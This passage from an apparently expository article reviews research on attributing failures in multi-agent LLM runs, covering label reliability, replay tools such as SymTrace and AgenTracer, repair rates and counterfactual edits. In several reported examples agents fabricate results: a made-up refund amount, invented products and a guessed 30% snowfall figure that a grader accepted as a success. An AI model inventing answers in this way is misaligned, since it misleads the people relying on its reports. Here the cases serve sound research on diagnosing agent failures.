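These scores all measure agreement with a label, but the labelled step may not have caused the failure. Shen and colleagues measured how an agent's chance of success changed during failed coding runs. Only 7 of 188 answers from four judge models named the step where that chance fell most. Two of the judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator marked one in only 1 of the 10, but the chance of success hadn't fallen at half of the human-marked steps the researchers tested.

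Sometimes the log lacks the evidence needed to find the cause of a failure. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed for this reason. In TraceElephant, which includes the inputs, a judge found the marked step in 30% of runs when given the full record and 17% when given only the outputs. Letting the judge rerun the system from the steps it suspected raised the 30% only to 33%.

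Annotators may also mark a symptom rather than the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they often choose a later step than the one where the wrong belief first entered a plan or a list of facts. It traced 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 faulty handovers between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Changing the verification step might rescue many of these runs, but it wouldn't remove the original errors.

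A method can even score well without reading the run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

### Correcting one action at a time

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay instead of human judgement to label the decisive step in a failed run. DeepSeek-R1 reads the run, its error messages and the correct solution. It writes a corrected action for the first step, and the system continues the run from there. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step. The decisive step is the first one whose correction leads to success.

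This is a direct application of the rescue test, but it gives each step only one replay and doesn't check whether the run would have succeeded without the correction. Suppose the real mistake is at step 6, and continuing from any earlier step has a 10% chance of success whatever the correction. The chance that at least one of the first five replays succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In those cases, the method would label a harmless step as the cause. The mislabeled step always comes before the real cause, because the search stops at the first success.

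AgenTracer also creates failures by corrupting one action in a successful run. Here too, the failure may be due to chance, because the run might have failed on a second attempt without the corruption. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

The labels were still useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them, and not given the correct answers to the tasks, found the marked step in 37.3% of the shorter Who&When runs and 20.7% of the longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 38.8% and 19.0%.

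### Replaying a run from its recording

*Repair or Resample?* examines whether repair methods correct the error in a failed run or merely give the agent another chance. Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up a dataset called SymFail.

Three annotators independently marked the earliest step in each failure that someone could usefully change. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. They also labeled each failure with a main category and every other category that applied. All three agreed on the step and all the categories in 39.2% of cases. A fourth annotator made the final decision, which matched none of the three original sets of labels in 18.7% of cases.

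The researchers built SymTrace to replay these runs. During the original run, it records every request to the model or a tool, the result, and the order of events. During a replay, it restarts the agent system from the beginning and intercepts its requests. If a request matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the recorded result without calling the model or tool again. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace can add an instruction to the model's input, and from then on the model and tools respond live.

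Without an added instruction, replaying up to the marked step reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. Each failure had three attempts of each kind, and a judge model decided whether the new failure matched the original. All three replays reproduced the original failure in 52.4% of cases, and all three full reruns did so in 41.4%.

Replay restored the earlier steps exactly every time, but it then regenerated the marked step, so the agent could make a different choice there. The advantage over a full rerun was also limited because 71% of the failures had only two or three recorded events to restore. Replay raised the reproduction rate by 9.8 percentage points for these failures and by 25.7 points for those with at least nine events.

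### What the repair rates count

The researchers then compared six ways of repairing the failures. Three restarted the whole task and allowed up to three attempts. The first simply tried again, the second gave the agent its previous answer and asked it to reflect on what was wrong, and the third added general criticism of that answer. The other three methods replayed the run up to one step, added an instruction there, and allowed a single attempt.

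| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Specific instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

In the most successful method, a set of rules and a judge model checked for signs of trouble, such as repeated requests, unresolved errors or answers without evidence. At the first step that looked suspicious enough, the system told the agent which signs it had found and asked it to revise the step. The two generic instructions only asked the agent to check the task requirements and correct any problem.

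The gap between 20.15% and 3.73% is large, but the two methods differed in both the step and the instruction. Luan and colleagues didn't test the generic instruction at the suspicious step, or continue from that step with no instruction at all. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the more specific instruction. It also can't show how many of the 108 repaired runs would have succeeded from the same step anyway.

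A full rerun did not reproduce the original failure in 32% of attempts, but up to three reruns repaired only 6.90% of the failures. Most of the attempts that didn't reproduce the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way. A developer who sees a failure disappear on a second attempt still has to check whether the task succeeded.

A repair means only that the benchmark's grader accepted the final answer. In one task, the agent had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It never found the weather records, but on one full rerun it answered 30% and wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns. The grader accepted the answer, so the rerun counted as a repair.

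The 6.90% repair rate for full reruns is also questionable. Full reruns left 499 failures unrepaired. Each of those should have had three attempts, and each repaired failure at least one, so the researchers should have made at least 1,534 attempts. Their log lists only 1,021 calls for this method. Either the log is incomplete or some attempts ended before the agent called the model, in which case the method had fewer real chances to repair failures than the table suggests.

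### Comparing edited and unedited continuations

Some failed runs were unlucky and would succeed if the agent continued from an earlier point with nothing changed. To measure the effect of an edit, the developer therefore has to rerun the agent from the same point both with and without the edit.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices chose the wrong supplier at step 12. The developer restores the run to just before this step, replaces the choice with the right supplier, and lets the agent continue. The developer does this 100 times, and 30 of the runs succeed. The developer then does another 100 runs with the wrong choice left in place. The agent sometimes notices the mistake later, and 18 of the 100 succeed.

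effect of the edit = 30% − 18% = 12 percentage points

The standard error of this difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 6.0 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore 12 plus or minus 11.7 points, or about 0 to 24. The edit probably helps, but the benefit could be very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 12 points, the developer would need about 195 continuations of each version.

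The edit lowers the failure rate from 82% to 70%, so the attributable fraction is 12/82, or about 15%. Without the comparison, the developer might have concluded that the edit rescues 30% of the continuations. The agent still fails in 70% of the continuations with the right supplier, so something later in the run must also be going wrong. These figures apply only to this run, and more continuations of it couldn't show how often choosing the wrong supplier makes the agent fail on other invoices.

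The developer also has to decide what counts as an unedited run. Keeping the original action at step 12 tests whether that action was harmful, while letting the agent choose again tests whether the edit is better than another attempt. If the agent usually picks the right supplier when it chooses again, the edit may look very effective in the first comparison and almost useless in the second.

Canale and Soulis use the first kind of comparison to test how well 13 models can diagnose failures. Each model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop, continue the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, and subtract the original's success rate from the replacement's. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, though its lead over the other models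 could be due to chance.

With only five continuations of each version, the result for a single failure would be very imprecise, with a margin of error of about 52 points in the invoice example. The average over 62 failures is much more reliable, but Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself, with an average success rate of 3.5%. A typical collection of failed runs would include more that failed through bad luck, which would leave a correction less room to raise the success rate.

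When the edit adds a message, the comparison run should also receive one, because an interruption can make an agent reconsider its plan whatever the message contains. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which tests security agents, compares a message that removes a suspected obstacle with a placebo message delivered at the same moment.

### When the original situation can't be restored

A recording restores what the agent saw, but not necessarily the outside world. If an agent created an order at step 4, replaying the recorded confirmation doesn't put the order back in the shop's database, so the agent won't find it if it looks for it later. Luan and colleagues noted this limit but didn't exclude the failures it could affect. In one of their replays, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the new one because there had been too many requests.

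Rebuilding the environment avoids some of these problems, but it isn't possible for every run. Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer and reproduced 74% of the coding runs they tried. The others printed values that changed each time. Excluding such runs is the safe choice, but the remaining sample may under-represent failures that depend on timing or chance. For tasks that use the network, *SecondChance* (2026) checks tool outputs and database values before the agent continues, and treats a result as unverified if it depends on a later difference between replays.

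Restoring identical files may not be enough to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored exact snapshots into programs that started with the same random seed. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 in one measurement and 20 in another. When the researchers also restored the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, all 24 matched. Agreement between two replays therefore doesn't show that either one matches the original.

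### Edits that do too much

An edit can make a failed run succeed by doing part of the agent's work, just as a hint added to the instructions can. This is a particular risk with AgenTracer's analyser because it sees the correct solution, although it is told to fix the local error without revealing the whole answer.

Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by allowing only one action and deleting any free text in it, such as the stated reason for a refund. This stops the diagnosing model from passing the agent a plan, but the action can still contain the result of a long calculation, such as the exact refund due. Testing a placebo message doesn't show whether the edit gave useful guidance or disclosed the answer. The developer has to read the edit and judge whether the agent could reasonably have made that choice with the information it had at the time.

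Several edits may also fix the same run, as in the earlier example of the deleted reports, and replaying them doesn't settle which one to call the cause. Other failures may need two changes at once. For 5 of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, none of the 13 models found a single action that repaired the run, although one might exist.

### Faults that no single step contains

Replaying from the middle of a run keeps everything that came before, including the instructions and any plan based on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that returning to a recent checkpoint would have helped in only a minority of failures, because in most of them the agent would have resumed the same faulty plan.

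Two failures that Luan and colleagues describe in detail show how a fault in the set-up can look like a fault in a step. In one, the agent had to calculate a refund from a customer's orders, but its instructions contained a placeholder instead of the shop's web address. It tried the placeholder as an address, got an error, tried again with "https://" in front, and then made up an amount. The annotators marked the first error as the decisive step. But no change to the agent's later choices could have given it access to the orders without also supplying the address.

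In the other, an agent had to list the products in a recent order. It invented "Product A" and "Product B", then added that it would need to visit the shop's website to get the real data. The annotators marked this as a mismatch between the agent's plan and its action. However, agents in the full reruns were instructed to give their answer along with a brief description of the evidence they would need, and the original answer had this form. If the original instructions contained the same request, they may have encouraged the agent to describe the evidence instead of collecting it.

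Adding an instruction at the marked step to visit the site might rescue such a run, and the failure would then look like a bad decision at that step. To test the original instructions, the developer has to correct them, rerun the task from the beginning, and compare the result with that of the uncorrected version.
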